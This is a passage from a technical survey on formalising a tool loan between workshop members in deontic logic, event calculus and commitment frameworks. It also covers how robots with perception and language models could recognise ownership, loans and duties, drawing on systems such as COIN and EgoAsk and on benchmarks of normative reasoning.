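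### Power in the logic of action

Rong and Ding approximate power in their logic of "seeing to it that" with the formula `◇[a]Xφ`. Here `◇` means "it is possible that" and `X` means "at the next stage", so agent a has an available action that guarantees φ at the next stage. In their example, b has offered to sell a phone and a can accept:

`◇[a]X(O_a[a]p1 ∧ O_b[b]p2)`

If a accepts, then at the next stage a has a new duty to pay (p1) and b has a new duty to hand over the phone (p2).

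Lending can begin in the same way. Once Ana has offered the drill, Ben can accept it and so acquire a duty. With one stage per day and b standing for Ben, a first attempt on day 1 would be:

`◇[b]XXXX(¬returned → O_b[b]bring)`

Ben has an action that guarantees that he ought to bring the drill on day 5 if it is not yet back. The four `X`s have to come before the `O_b` because `O_b` evaluates only the actions open to Ben at one stage. Nothing he does on day 1 guarantees that he will bring the drill on day 5, since he will still be free to keep it. If he had a duty on day 1 to guarantee a return by day 5, he could fulfil it only by returning the drill immediately.

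The attempt still fails, because `[b]` covers every way events could continue after Ben accepts. In some, Ana extends the loan on day 3, so Ben has no duty on day 5. The formula is therefore false, although Ben can borrow the drill. The designer has to add "and Ana has not changed the terms" to the condition, and a similar exception for anyone else who can alter the loan.

Rong and Ding acknowledge two weaknesses in their formula for power. The single `X` is somewhat arbitrary, because an ability to change someone's duties two stages from now is also a power. They cannot leave it out, because in their logic actions at a stage do not affect what people ought to do at that same stage. With one stage per day, an extension that Ana grants on day 5 comes too late to cancel Ben's duty on day 5, though the delay would be harmless if each stage lasted a minute.

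The other weakness is that `◇` expresses physical possibility, so Ana loses her power to extend the loan whenever her phone is dead. Rong and Ding offer an alternative:

`□G'([a]φ → Xψ)`

`□` means "however things develop" and `G'` means "now and at every later stage", so the formula means that whenever a does φ, ψ is true at the next stage. Ana can have this power without being able to use it today. But on the ordinary reading of `□`, the formula is trivially true of any act she can never perform, so she would have the power to make Ben owe her a car by jumping over the moon. Rong and Ding suggest a broader reading of `□` for the formula.

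### A loan without a date

Their own example of a loan is money borrowed with no fixed date for repayment, where the borrower has to pay interest every year until repaying the principal:

`U(q, O_a[a]p)`

Here q means that a repays the principal and p that a pays the year's interest. In their definition, `U(φ, ψ)` is true if φ is true now or at some later stage, and ψ is true at every stage before that. The event that ends the duty therefore comes first, whereas in the LTL formula `p U q` it comes second. One sentence of explanation in the paper has the two arguments the other way round, but the formal definition, the example and the axiom for `U` all agree:

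`U(φ, ψ) ↔ (φ ∨ (ψ ∧ X U(φ, ψ)))`

By this definition, the loan formula is true only if the borrower does eventually repay the principal. If a pays interest for life and never repays, the formula is false, even though a had a duty to pay interest every year. Adding an alternative for that case solves the problem:

`U(q, O_a[a]p) ∨ G' O_a[a]p`

Both versions cover only the duty that the borrower has until repaying the principal, like Ben's duty to keep the drill indoors. The designer has to write the duty to repay separately.

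### What the owner keeps

Ana still owns the drill while Ben has it, so a formal account must also show what her ownership consists of during the loan. According to *Back to Bundles* (2014), an article on the philosophy of property, Hohfeld's analysis showed that the everyday idea of ownership treats several distinct legal relations as one. For much of the following century, the dominant view was that ownership is a bundle of relations with no essential connection between them.

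A loan splits up the bundle of ownership rights. Ben gets the freedom to use the drill, while Ana keeps the power to sell it or give it away and gains a claim to have it back. Both can object if Carla takes it. Ana also gives up the freedom to take the drill whenever she likes. The agent-general rule against using other people's things never restricts an owner's use of her own things, so a robot with only that rule would find no violation if Ana took the drill off Ben's bench on day 2, while he was halfway through a job.

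Whether Ana may take the drill back depends on whether Ben's permission to use it is protected from interference. Farrell and colleagues, following Jeremy Bentham, call a permission with this protection a vested liberty. If Ana says "use it whenever it's lying there", Ben's permission is not protected and she may take the drill back at any time. If she lends it for five days, his permission is normally protected, and she needs a power of recall to end the loan early.

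More recent legal scholars have found the bundle view too loose, since it implies that the right to possess a thing and the right to transfer it belong together only by accident. A designer can draw on both views by having the robot assume that a tool's owner has all the usual rights over it, and then record a loan as a set of exceptions. That would take one entry for each tool on the shelf and a few more for each tool on loan. Because the entries describe relations between people, the scheme would also work for things with no location, such as a software licence.

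### The library at Imperial College

Researchers have studied borrowing most closely through a few sentences from the library regulations at Imperial College London. *A principled approach to developing legal knowledge systems* (van Kralingen, Visser and colleagues, 1999) reproduces them. A borrower must complete a separate form for each volume, should return books by the date due, and must not exceed an allowance of 6 books for undergraduates, 10 for postgraduates or 20 for academic staff. The library issues no books to anyone with an overdue book. Van Kralingen and colleagues added an exception for people with written permission from the Dean.

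In *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, Jones and Sergot (1995) used these regulations to argue that a program needs some form of deontic logic as soon as it has to distinguish what ought to be the case from what is the case. If a programmer enters "books come back by the date due" as a fact, the program can never find an overdue book, and the rule about borrowers with overdue books never applies. A 1992 version of the paper dealt with the representation of law, and the 1995 version also covers the specification of computer systems.

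Having an "ought" is not enough, however. Lutz (2022), in *Deontic Paradoxes in Library Lending Regulations*, describes how three simple rules about lending lead to a contradiction in standard deontic logic. The borrower must return the book by the date due. If the borrower does so, the library must not take disciplinary action. If the borrower does not, the library must take it. Let r mean that the book is back on time and d that the library takes action. One common way to write the rules, together with the fact that the book is late, is:

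1. `O r`
2. `O(r → ¬d)`
3. `¬r → O d`
4. `¬r`

The first two lines imply `O ¬d`, because in an ideal world the book is back and nobody is punished. The last two imply `O d`. The library therefore both ought and ought not to punish the borrower, a contradiction in standard deontic logic known as the Chisholm paradox. Rewriting line 2 as `r → O ¬d` removes the contradiction. But an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the new line 2 follows from line 4 alone, and a library rule should not follow from the fact that a book is late.

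Lutz hypothesized that Flint, a language for comparing interpretations of laws, avoids the paradox, and proposed to test this. In Flint, a duty frame lists the acts that create, enforce and end a duty. For the drill, these would be lending it, asking for a new drill bit, and returning it. Because acts create and end duties, a late book creates no duty that depends on its being on time. Lutz had not proved the hypothesis, but based it partly on a similar logic of actions that is known to express such rules without contradiction.

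Van Kralingen and colleagues used the regulations to design a program that lists broken norms and who broke them. They describe each norm in a frame with eight slots, including its subject, its conditions and whether it expresses an "ought", an "ought not", a "may" or a "can". The frame has no slot for the counterparty. They also noticed that the article on allowances can yield two norms, one forbidding a borrower to exceed the allowance and another forbidding the librarian to issue the extra book. In a workshop where a robot hands out the tools, "nobody may have more than two of Ana's tools" could likewise bind both the robot and Ben.

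### Keeping one loan apart from the next

If Ben borrows the same drill twice, he has a separate duty to return it each time. *The Life and Times of Identified, Situated, and Conflicting Norms* (Abrahams and Bacon, 2002) shows what goes wrong when a program does not distinguish such duties. In the paper's example, John borrows a library book in June and returns it. He borrows it again in July, and his dog eats it. Let A mean that John returns the book. Standard deontic logic represents each duty as `OA`, and since "`OA` and `OA`" is equivalent to `OA`, only one duty remains. A is true because of the return in June, so John appears to have done everything he should.

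Abrahams and Bacon instead treat every borrowing, return and duty as a separate entry with its own identifier. A general rule, such as "return books within 14 days", works as a function that takes a borrowing event and produces a duty. The July duty therefore refers to the July borrowing, and only a return between 1 and 15 July can fulfil it. Each duty ends when the borrower fulfils or violates it, or when something makes it void.

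Identifiers alone do not determine which act fulfils which duty. If Peter orders two pizzas separately on the same night and one arrives, that delivery could match either order. Abrahams and Bacon add an entry that allocates the delivery to one of the orders, for example the earlier one.

### The loan as a series of events

The event calculus is a logic in which events start and stop facts. Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot proposed it in 1986, as Bragaglia, Chesani and colleagues (2012), in *Reactive Event Calculus for Monitoring Global Computing Applications*, recount. The changeable facts are called fluents. In the rules below, A lends object O to B until day D:

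```
initiates(lend(A, B, O, D), may(B, use, O))
initiates(lend(A, B, O, D), must(B, return, O, A, D))

terminates(extend(A, B, O, E), must(B, return, O, A, D))
initiates(extend(A, B, O, E), must(B, return, O, A, E))

terminates(return(B, O, A), may(B, use, O))
terminates(return(B, O, A), must(B, return, O, A, D))

terminates(timeout(B, O, A, D), may(B, use, O))
initiates(timeout(B, O, A, D), must(B, bring, newBit, A, D+3))
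```

A timeout is an event that the program generates at the end of day D if the duty with that deadline is still in force. In Farrell and colleagues' version, a fluent is true at time T if some event started it at or before T and no later event has stopped it by T. Suppose Ana lends Ben the drill on day 1 until day 5 and, on day 3, extends the loan to day 8. On day 6 the robot finds that the duty with the day 5 deadline ended on day 3 and that the duty with the day 8 deadline is in force, so Ben is not late. If he returns the drill on day 9, the timeout on day 8 has already started a duty to bring a new bit within three days. The duty to return the drill stayed in force after the timeout because nothing had stopped it.

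An event can stop a fluent only if it happens after the event that started the fluent. If the robot recorded only the day, and Ben borrowed and returned the drill on the same day, the return would not count as later than the borrowing, so the robot would treat him as owing the drill forever. Recording the time of day avoids this.

Farrell and colleagues built a reasoner in Java that tracks contracts in this way. They based their approach on a sample of tens of service agreements, and their worked example is a contract for an email service. If the customer doesn't pay within a month, the provider gains the power to end the service without notice. A breach can therefore create a power for the injured party instead of a duty for the party in breach. Ana might prefer this arrangement. If Ben were late, she could ask for a new bit, and he would have to buy one only if she did. The reasoner also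 accepts hypothetical events and can withdraw them, so a robot could work out what Ben would owe if he came back on day 10.

The drawback of this flexibility is that words such as "must" and "may" have no built-in meaning. The reasoner would accept both a rule that obliges Ben to take the drill outside and a rule that forbids it. Farrell and colleagues leave such conflicts to a separate tool. A terminating rule in their system also ends every instance of the kind of duty it names, so if "return" were a single kind of duty, one such rule could end Ben's duties to return the drill and the saw at once. Events that mark a duty as fulfilled carry an instance number, which serves the same purpose as Abrahams and Bacon's identifiers.

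### The loan as a commitment

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, built the parties into the notation. `C(x, y, G, p)` means that the debtor x is committed to the creditor y, within the group G, to bring about the condition p. For the drill:

`C(Ben, Ana, workshop, Ana has the drill back by day 5)`

The group supplies the background norms and settles disputes between the debtor and the creditor. Singh defined six operations on commitments, and most steps in the loan are instances of these operations.

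| Operation | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The commitment begins. | Ben accepts the drill. |
| Discharge | The debtor satisfies it. | Ana has the drill back. |
| Cancel | The debtor revokes it. | Ben announces that he is keeping the drill. |
| Release | The creditor or the group ends it. | Ana tells Ben to keep the drill. |
| Delegate | Someone else becomes the debtor. | Dan takes over the drill and the duty. |
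| Assign | Someone else becomes the creditor. | Ana sells the drill to Carla, and Ben now owes it to her. |

An extension is a release followed by a new commitment with a later date. The event calculus rules above have no equivalent of "assign", so if Ana sold the drill on day 3, the robot would still expect Ben to return it to her.

Singh defined a power as a commitment about commitments. Under his definition, Ana can extend Ben's loan if the workshop has a commitment to her to change his deadline when she asks. This fits a library, where a reader asks for a renewal and the staff enter a new date. It fits two friends less well, because Ana can change Ben's deadline just by telling him. If the rest of the workshop ignored her, then under the definition the old deadline would still stand and the workshop would be in breach.

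Damage also fits this scheme. In Singh's example, Andy damages someone's car. If he borrowed it, he may have explicitly promised to repair any damage. Otherwise, a convention of his society might require him to pay. He might also pay only because he thinks good people fix what they damage, whether or not his society has such a norm. Even if Ben has always paid for what he broke, the robot can't tell from his payments alone whether a workshop norm required them.

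Later work replaced the group with a condition. In *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, `C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)` means that the debtor will bring about the consequent if the antecedent is true:

`C(Ben, Ana, Ana hands over the drill, Ben returns it by day 5)`

This commitment can exist before the loan starts. It is conditional when Ana and Ben make the arrangement, becomes "detached" when Ana hands over the drill, and ends as satisfied or violated. If she never hands it over, the commitment expires without Ben having violated it.

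Singh's 1999 paper deliberately left out time and did not define a formal semantics. *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus* (Chesani, Mello and colleagues, 2012) supplied much of what was missing. It expresses commitments as event calculus rules that include data and measured time, and the accompanying monitoring tools are publicly available. Chesani and colleagues did this work partly because few people had adopted commitments after more than a decade of research.

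### A language for rights and powers

*Library Regulation*, an example from the documentation of the language DCPL, comes closest to a loan that a program could read directly. A member has the power to borrow a book. Using this power creates a "borrowing", an object that records the lender, the borrower, the item and a time limit of one month. The borrowing contains a duty with a holder (the borrower), a counterparty (the lender) and a condition for violation (the time limit has passed). It also gives the lender the power to request the book back at any moment. If the borrower violates the duty, the lender gains the power to impose a fine.

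Keeping these norms inside the borrowing makes it easy to see which loan each belongs to. However, the example has a gap in how it handles early recall. The lender's request creates a second duty to return the book, but this duty has no time limit, so a borrower who ignores the request violates nothing until the original month is over. A version for Ana's drill would also need a deadline for returning it after a recall and a power to extend the loan.

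Library members can start loans themselves because the library has agreed in advance to lend to all of them. Between friends, the power to start a loan of Ana's drill belongs to Ana. A designer who copied the library's rule would let anybody in the workshop borrow the drill without asking her.

### Lending on and loss

Suppose that Ben lends the drill to Dan on day 3 and Dan may refuse to give it back. In Rong and Ding's logic, Ben can have a duty to bring the drill only if he has an action that guarantees he will bring it. He no longer has such an action, so `O_b[b]bring` is false on day 5, and Ben has escaped his duty by lending out a drill that was not his to lend. To prevent this, the designer would have to forbid the lending itself, or give Ben duties that he can always carry out, such as asking Dan for the drill and telling Ana where it is.

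The event calculus rules handle this better at first. Nothing has ended Ben's duty, so it continues, and Dan gets no permission to use the drill. But if Dan takes the drill straight to Ana, the duty still doesn't end, because the rule that ends it requires Ben to return the drill. The robot would then record the drill as overdue even though Ana had it back. Letting anyone's return end the duty would fix that.

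Commitments have an operation for this case, delegation, but Singh's original definition lets the new debtor or the group carry it out and doesn't mention the creditor. Dan could therefore replace Ben without Ana's consent, although she may have lent the drill only because she trusted Ben. In Singh's lecture slides *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019), the original debtor remains ultimately responsible after a delegation, which protects Ana much better. Even then, delegation transfers only the duty to return the drill and doesn't settle whether Dan may use it in the meantime. In the DCPL example, the lender is always the library, so a loan from one member to another can't arise.

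Suppose the drill falls into a canal on day 4. In Rong and Ding's logic, Ben's duty to return it disappears because he cannot fulfil it, whether or not he was careless, and no other duty replaces it. Under the event calculus rules, the duty remains, so the robot would keep reminding him to return the lost drill. With commitments, he violates his promise when the deadline passes, even if the loss was not his fault. However, Singh's scheme allows for cancellation policies, so the workshop could let a borrower cancel the duty to return a lost tool if he commits to paying for it. The DCPL example would let the lender fine Ben, but it contains no duty to replace the drill.

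A designer can repair each of these failures with a few extra rules. The repairs are easiest in the event calculus, where loss can be one more event that ends the duty to return the drill and, if Ben was at fault, starts a duty to replace it. Writing commitments in the event calculus, as Chesani and colleagues do, also keeps the debtor and the creditor explicit, so it is the most practical starting point for the drill. The frameworks can't determine who should bear the loss or whether Ben may lend the drill to someone else. Ana and Ben have to agree on those points, or the workshop has to have a custom that covers them.

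| | Action logic (Rong and Ding) | Event calculus (Farrell and colleagues) | Commitments (Singh) | DCPL (*Library Regulation*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bearer** | Index on the operator | Parameter, if the designer adds one | Debtor | Holder |
| **Counterparty** | None | Parameter, if the designer adds one | Creditor | Counterparty |
| **Deadline** | A fixed number of stages | Timer | None in 1999, added later | Time limit |
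| **Power** | An available action that changes later duties | A fact that events start and stop | The group's commitment to act on request | Separate clause |
| **Repair after breach** | Separate formula | New duty or power after a timeout | Policy or further commitment | Power to fine |
| **Reasoning tools** | Decision procedure in principle | Java reasoner | Event calculus monitors | Needs an interpreter |
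| **Lending on** | Ben can escape his duty | Dan's return does not count | Dan can replace Ben without Ana's consent | Only the library can lend |
| **Loss** | The duty disappears | The duty never ends | A breach regardless of fault | A fine but no replacement |

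## Recognising a loan with perception and language models

The formal accounts of the loan all take as given that Ana lent Ben her drill until day 5. Unless someone types this fact in, a robot in the workshop has to infer it from what it sees and hears. Perception systems can help the robot find out who owns the drill, and it might be able to use a language model to judge what Ben owes.

### One scene with several explanations

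On day 3 the robot sees Ben drilling a hole with the drill that hung on Ana's hook last week. At least five situations would look like this:

| Situation | Did Ana agree? | Who owns the drill now? | Must it go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Yes | Ana | By day 5 |
| Standing permission | Yes, for any time | Ana | When Ben has finished |
| Gift | Yes | Ben | No |
| Taking without leave | No | Ana | At once |
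| Joint ownership | No need | Ana and Ben | No |

To tell these apart, the robot has to store who owned the drill before it changed hands, whether the owner agreed, and whether and when she expects it back. The robot can't infer any of this from Ben's possession of the drill. His use of it can even mislead the robot, because during a loan the borrower usually handles the tool more than the owner does.

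Seeing the drill change hands would help, but a loan and a gift look the same on camera. They differ in what Ana and Ben said, perhaps in a text message. Seeing no handover is also weak evidence that Ben took the drill without asking, because the robot may have been in another room. Suppose that 95% of the tools on other people's benches are there with the owner's agreement, that all of those tools were handed over in the workshop, and that the robot sees 40% of these handovers. If it saw no handover of the drill, the chance that Ben took it without asking is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6), or about 8%. If the robot saw 99% of handovers, the chance would be 84%.

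### How COIN guesses an owner

*Whose Is This?* presents COIN, a system that tries to distinguish an object's owner from someone using it temporarily. It starts from a log of timestamped captions, such as "Mary looks for the Marker". In the design, an image-captioning model writes these captions from what the robot sees.

For each object, a program summarises from the log how often and how recently each person used, moved or cleaned it. GPT-4o (November 2024 version) receives this summary, each person's family role and occupation, and a list of nearby or similar-looking objects, with their owners if the robot knows them. It then gives each person an ownership score between 0 and 1. The scores need not add up to 1, because several people may own the same thing. COIN treats an object as shared if the top scores are all at least 0.80, lie within 0.08 of each other, and are at least 0.20 above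 the next person's.

COIN uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores into a set of plausible answers with a known error rate, because a language model's score of 0.85 does not mean an 85% chance of being right. The researchers first run the system on objects whose owners they know. For each object, they subtract the highest score given to a true owner from 1. With nine such objects and an error rate of 20%, the method takes the eighth smallest difference. If this is 0.4, anyone who scores at least 0.6 for a new object counts as a plausible owner. If Ben scores 0.85 for the drill, Ana 0.65 and Carla 0.10, the set contains Ben and Ana.

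The researchers state that this set includes all the true owners at least 80% of the time. Their calibration supports only the weaker claim that it includes at least one of them, because they measured the shortfall of the best-scoring owner alone. If Ana and Dan owned the drill jointly and Dan scored 0.2, the set could leave him out without this counting as an error. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, so calibrating on brief borrowing would give little assurance about a loan of five days.

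COIN measures its uncertainty about an object as 1 minus the average score in the set, which is 0.25 for the drill. It asks about the most uncertain object first, in a question that names the one or two most likely owners, such as "Is this drill Ben's, Ana's or someone else's?" GPT-4o converts the reply into a yes or no for each person. COIN then uses these answers to rescore the remaining objects, and stops asking once its uncertainty about each one is about as low as it was for the least uncertain 5% of the calibration objects.

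This procedure could miss a long loan. If Ben has used the drill every day and Ana has not touched it, Ben might score 0.97 and Ana 0.30. The set would then contain only Ben, with an uncertainty of 0.03, so COIN would ask about the drill late or not at all.

COIN discards most of the information in even a good answer. If Ana replies, "It's mine, but Ben has it until Friday," COIN records a yes for Ana and a no for Ben, but it cannot record the Friday deadline. It infers owners and does not represent a duty to return anything.

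### The test in a simulated home

The researchers tested COIN in a simulated home with a father, a mother and a son. The log covered seven days and contained 3,425 events involving 34 objects. The objects' movements came from an existing dataset of household routines, to which the researchers added owners and users.

They compared COIN with two simple rules. One, modelled on the Yale robot, names the last person who used the object, though that robot also considered the object's position and colour. The other names the most frequent user. The scores below are the share of objects for which each method named exactly the right set of owners. The published tables don't give the group sizes, but only the sizes shown here fit all the scores.

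| Objects | Last user | Most frequent user | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used only by their owner (10) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| Temporary sharing (15) | 0.600 | 0.733 | 0.987 |
| Used equally by several owners (9) | 0.111 | 0.111 | 1.000 |
| All (34) | 0.588 | 0.647 | 0.988 |

COIN's lead comes from asking questions. When the researchers turned questions off, its overall score fell from 0.988 to 0.574, slightly below the last-user rule and further below the most-frequent-user rule. With questions on, it asked about an average of 28.4 of the 34 objects per run, never asking about the same object twice. Removing the usage log left the score at 0.988 but raised the average to 32.5 questions, about four more. Some of COIN's questions were about the sofa and the bed, which most people would assume a family shares.

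The simple rules rarely failed by mistaking a borrower for an owner, so the middle row of the table is only weak evidence that COIN can recognise borrowing. The last-user rule had a precision of 0.867 on these 15 objects, so it named a true owner 13 times. In four of its six failures it named only one owner of an object that belonged to several people. The most-frequent-user rule had a precision of 1.000 and never named a borrower, because owners in this simulation used their things more than borrowers did. During Ana's loan the borrower uses the object more, so the same rule would name Ben if it were given a log of only those five days.

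The simulated borrowing also left out what makes something a loan. At the start of each period of use, the program picked a user at random, with some chance of picking a non-owner. Nobody asked for the object, agreed to lend it or set a date for its return. A newer model than GPT-4o might guess owners better from such a log, but no model could tell from it whether someone had borrowed an object or taken it without permission.

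### Watching for longer

COOL, the system of Huber and colleagues, relies on observation alone. Its language model is instructed to treat drinking from a cup, using it or picking it up as stronger evidence of ownership than holding it or standing near it. The model must also consider how often and how recently someone did these things, and whether the pattern holds across different places. COOL records only one person for each interaction, with an optional caption, so Ana's part in a handover would be recorded only if the caption mentioned her.

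Huber and colleagues also tested COOL on three hours of a television sitcom in which characters pass objects around and change clothes. It answered 84.3% of 30 questions about ownership correctly. Accuracy fell to 61.1% when the researchers deleted 60% of the detections of people and objects, and to 50.0% when they swapped identities at a rate of 50%. Identifying people correctly matters even more for a robot that tracks loans, because confusing Ben with Dan would assign the duty to the wrong person.

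On the real robot, commands such as "Find Simba's backpack" succeeded in at least nine of ten runs for every kind of task, including one with objects that looked alike. All the runs took place in one office.

COOL also chooses when to stay in a room and when to look elsewhere. In simulated office logs, this policy was better than eight simpler ones at judging whether a room had changed, but it missed about 400 changes per log. A version that moved 3.5 times as often missed 107. Handing over a drill takes a few seconds, so a robot like this would probably miss the start of many loans.

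Huber and colleagues acknowledge that ownership remains uncertain when people borrow objects, move them, or handle them only briefly. The system can then answer "shared" or "unknown", and they suggest adding name labels or having the system ask the people involved. "Unknown" is a safer answer than "Ben's", but it would not settle whether the robot should leave the drill on his bench.

### Asking while the object is in someone's hand

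EgoAsk, the smart-glasses system of Hu and colleagues, can store more of what people tell it. Its questions depend on the robot's chores and can cover who may use a cup as well as who owns it. A language model rates each missing fact from 0 to 2 for relevance to what the user is doing and from 0 to 2 for usefulness to the robot. The system multiplies the two ratings and asks about the fact with the highest product.

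EgoAsk also keeps the conditions in an answer. From "I only use this cup for drinking water", it stores the word "only" as well as the use. It could therefore store a statement such as "Ben may use this drill until Friday", which COIN could not. But the statement would stay in memory until a user corrected it. EgoAsk has no mechanism for creating a duty when a permission expires, so on Saturday it would not record the drill as overdue.

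In a study of EgoAsk, 18 people tidied five objects in each of three rounds. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their need to recall what they had been doing at 3.56 when EgoAsk asked questions during the tidying and 5.33 when it asked afterwards. They also found it easier to answer questions than to work out what information the robot lacked. One participant said they would hardly have mentioned an object's usual place or use without a question. Ana might likewise never mention the loan, because it is obvious to her. The study measured the effort of teaching but not the accuracy of what the system learned, and it didn't involve any borrowed objects.

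These results suggest that the best time for the robot to ask about a loan is when the drill changes hands. *Whose Is This?* cites research in which touching an object made people feel more strongly that it was theirs, so after Ben has used the drill for four days, Ana may be the more reliable person to ask.

### Judging norms from a video

If the robot has established that the drill is Ana's, it could show a language model the scene, or a transcript of what people said, and ask what ought to happen.

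*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of judgement on first-person video. A model watches a short clip, such as one of a hiking partner stuck in mud, and chooses the camera wearer's most appropriate next action from five options, along with the best reason for it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right in 53.7% of 1,853 cases, compared with 92.4% for people. More than 70% of the models' errors came from reasoning about norms and less than a quarter from misperceiving the scene.

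The newest systems in that test, including Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, date from the first half of 2025, so the gap may have narrowed or closed. The test's format is a more lasting limitation because every question is about what the camera wearer should do next. Even a perfect score would not show that a model can track what Ben owes Ana on Friday.

### Duties without the word "must"

Promises in a workshop are often informal. When Ben says, "I'll bring it back Friday," he takes on a duty without using the word "must". The word can also appear where there is no duty, as when Ana says, "You must try the new drill bits." Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, found that language models rely heavily on words like "must" when judging whether a duty exists.

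They took 445 everyday sentences that express no real obligation and 445 that do, such as one about a father who updates his children's emergency contacts at school. They asked models whether each sentence was "deontic", both as written and with "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" added. The table shows the share that GPT-4o (the version available in May 2025) classified as obligations.

| Sentences | Without an obligation word | With one |
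|---|---|---|
| No real obligation | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Real obligation | 0.06 | 0.99 |

GPT-4o therefore found duties in harmless advice and missed nearly all the real duties that had no keyword. People also responded to the words, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), the added words raised people's average rating of the everyday sentences from 1.90 to 3.33, and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90.

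Part of the effect may come from the wording of the question. Linguists call a sentence deontic if it talks about what someone must or may do, so a model could reasonably label "You must try the new drill bits" deontic even though nobody has a duty to try them. When the researchers asked instead whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o classified almost none of the everyday sentences as obligations, with or without the added words. Some other models still showed the bias.

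Simple remedies also reduced the bias. Two positive and two negative examples, together with an instruction to reason, cut the average share of false obligations across six models from 88% to 28%, while the models still recognised 95% of the real obligations. In 110 further cases, where someone had a duty but could not fulfil it, the added words made little difference to the models' answers about whether the duty still held. A designer who uses a language model to detect loans should therefore give it examples of promises that lack "must" and advice that contains it, and should ask it who owes what to whom instead of whether a sentence is deontic.

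### Drawing conclusions from rules

Recognising a duty is only useful if the robot can reason from it. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Phi-4, on short arguments about obligation and permission. GPT-4o, the best of them, judged 84.2% of the single-step arguments correctly without examples and 97.0% with one example of each pattern.

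Most of the models often wrongly rejected inferences from "obligatory" to "permitted", the kind of inference by which Ben may return the drill if he must return it. The wording explains some of the failures. For example, GPT-4o did not accept that a duty to look after your health implies that you "can choose to" do so, because it reasonably interpreted the phrase as meaning that doing so is optional.

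Models also tended to accept the inference known as Ross's paradox, from "You must tell the truth" to "You must tell the truth or lie". The inference is valid in standard deontic logic, but a robot that reasoned from "Ben must return the drill" to "Ben must return the drill or sell it" might count a sale as compliance.

Another set of arguments applied a general rule to a named person, as a robot must do with an agent-general norm. Here the models did worst on a fallacy that could easily arise in the workshop:

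- Whoever borrows a tool must return it.
- Carla did not borrow the drill.
- So Carla does not have to return it.

The conclusion does not follow, because Carla may have taken the drill without asking. GPT-4o's accuracy on single-step arguments also fell from 94% when the content was sensible to 72% when it contradicted common sense. This could matter in a workshop with unusual rules, such as one where borrowers keep a tool until the next person asks for it.

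### Long rulebooks

A loan between friends has few rules, but an institution's rules can run to many pages. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 problems in which a model applies tax law, airline baggage rules, immigration law or housing law to a case. On the 35 hardest tax calculations, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 44.4%. GPT-5.1 scored 44.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 41.2% and GPT-5.2 27.6%. With so few problems, most of these differences could be due to chance.

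Two months later, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) reported higher scores from models that could search and reread the statute in a file, instead of receiving the whole text in the prompt. GPT-5.2, with its extended reasoning switched off, rose from 30.3% to 60.0% on the tax problems. Qwen3.5-397B, a large model with downloadable weights, rose from 52.8% to 77.1%. Smaller models did worse with the same tools. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, fell from 34.0% to 11.4%. A household robot that runs a small model on its own hardware might therefore do better with a short rule in its prompt than with a handbook to search.

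These four tests of normative judgement cover real laws, everyday manners and formal logic, but none was designed to check whether a model can keep track of a duty until its deadline or keep several people's duties separate, so high scores would not show that a model could manage a shelf of borrowed tools.

### From a conversation to a record

A model can leave part of the reasoning to a separate program. In one version of the *DeonticBench* task, the model translates the rules and the case into Prolog, and the separate program works out the answer. With worked examples, this approach raised o3's score on the hardest baggage problems from 37.8% to 90.8%, but lowered its score on the tax problems from 33.5% to 15.2%. Many of the failed programs ran without an error message and gave the wrong answer, so a program that runs does not prove that the model understood the rules.

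The drill needs a much smaller translation. The designer can write the rules of lending once, as in the event calculus, and leave the model to turn a conversation into a single entry:

`lend(ana, ben, drill, day5)`

The model still has to get the lender, the borrower, the object and the date right, and recognise that the conversation was about a loan, not a gift. Ana can check all of this if the robot reads the entry back to her. A participant in the study by Hu and colleagues complained that the system's reply, "Okay, I've remembered it," did not show what it had remembered. If the robot instead asked, "Ben has your drill until Friday evening, is that right?", Ana could correct a mistake while Ben still has time to return the drill.

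## Learning the rules by watching others

A designer can program the rules of lending into a robot only if someone knows them and thinks to state them. If Ana's workshop gets a robot in its third year, there may be nobody who does both. The robot can still learn the rules by watching people borrow and return tools and noticing who is scolded. Researchers call this task norm identification.

### Why duties are harder to learn than prohibitions

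An observer can gather evidence about a prohibition throughout the day. Whenever Carla needs a drill and walks past Ana's without touching it, the observer has slightly more reason to think there is a rule against taking other people's tools. Evidence about a duty to return tools is rarer, because the duty comes into force only when somebody borrows one, which may happen twice a month.

Inaction is also hard to interpret. If the drill is still on Ben's bench after day 5, there may be no duty to return it, or Ben may have broken the duty, or he may have been unable to fulfil it because Ana had locked the workshop.

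Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.1 that the workshop has a norm of returning tools on time. Borrowers return them on time in 90% of cases if the norm exists and in 30% if it doesn't. The odds that the norm exists start at 1 to 9. Each on-time return multiplies them by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and each failure to return a tool on time multiplies them by 0.1/0.7 = 1/7.

| What the robot has seen | Odds | Probability of the norm |
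|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/9 | 0.10 |
| One return | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| Two returns | 1 | 0.50 |
| Three returns | 3 | 0.75 |
| Three returns, then one failure | 3/7 | 0.30 |

Ben's failure to return the drill outweighs any one of the returns because such a failure is rare if the norm exists and common if it doesn't. But if the robot knows that the workshop was locked on day 5, the failure is no evidence either way, since Ben could not have returned the drill even if the norm exists. The robot's belief in the norm should then stay at 0.75.

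A reprimand can turn a violation into evidence for the norm. Suppose people scold half of all late borrowers if the norm exists, and 5% if it doesn't. A late return multiplies the odds by 1/7 and a scolding multiplies them by 10, so together they raise the robot's belief from 0.75 to 0.81. If nobody scolds the borrower, the belief falls to 0.18.

### Early methods

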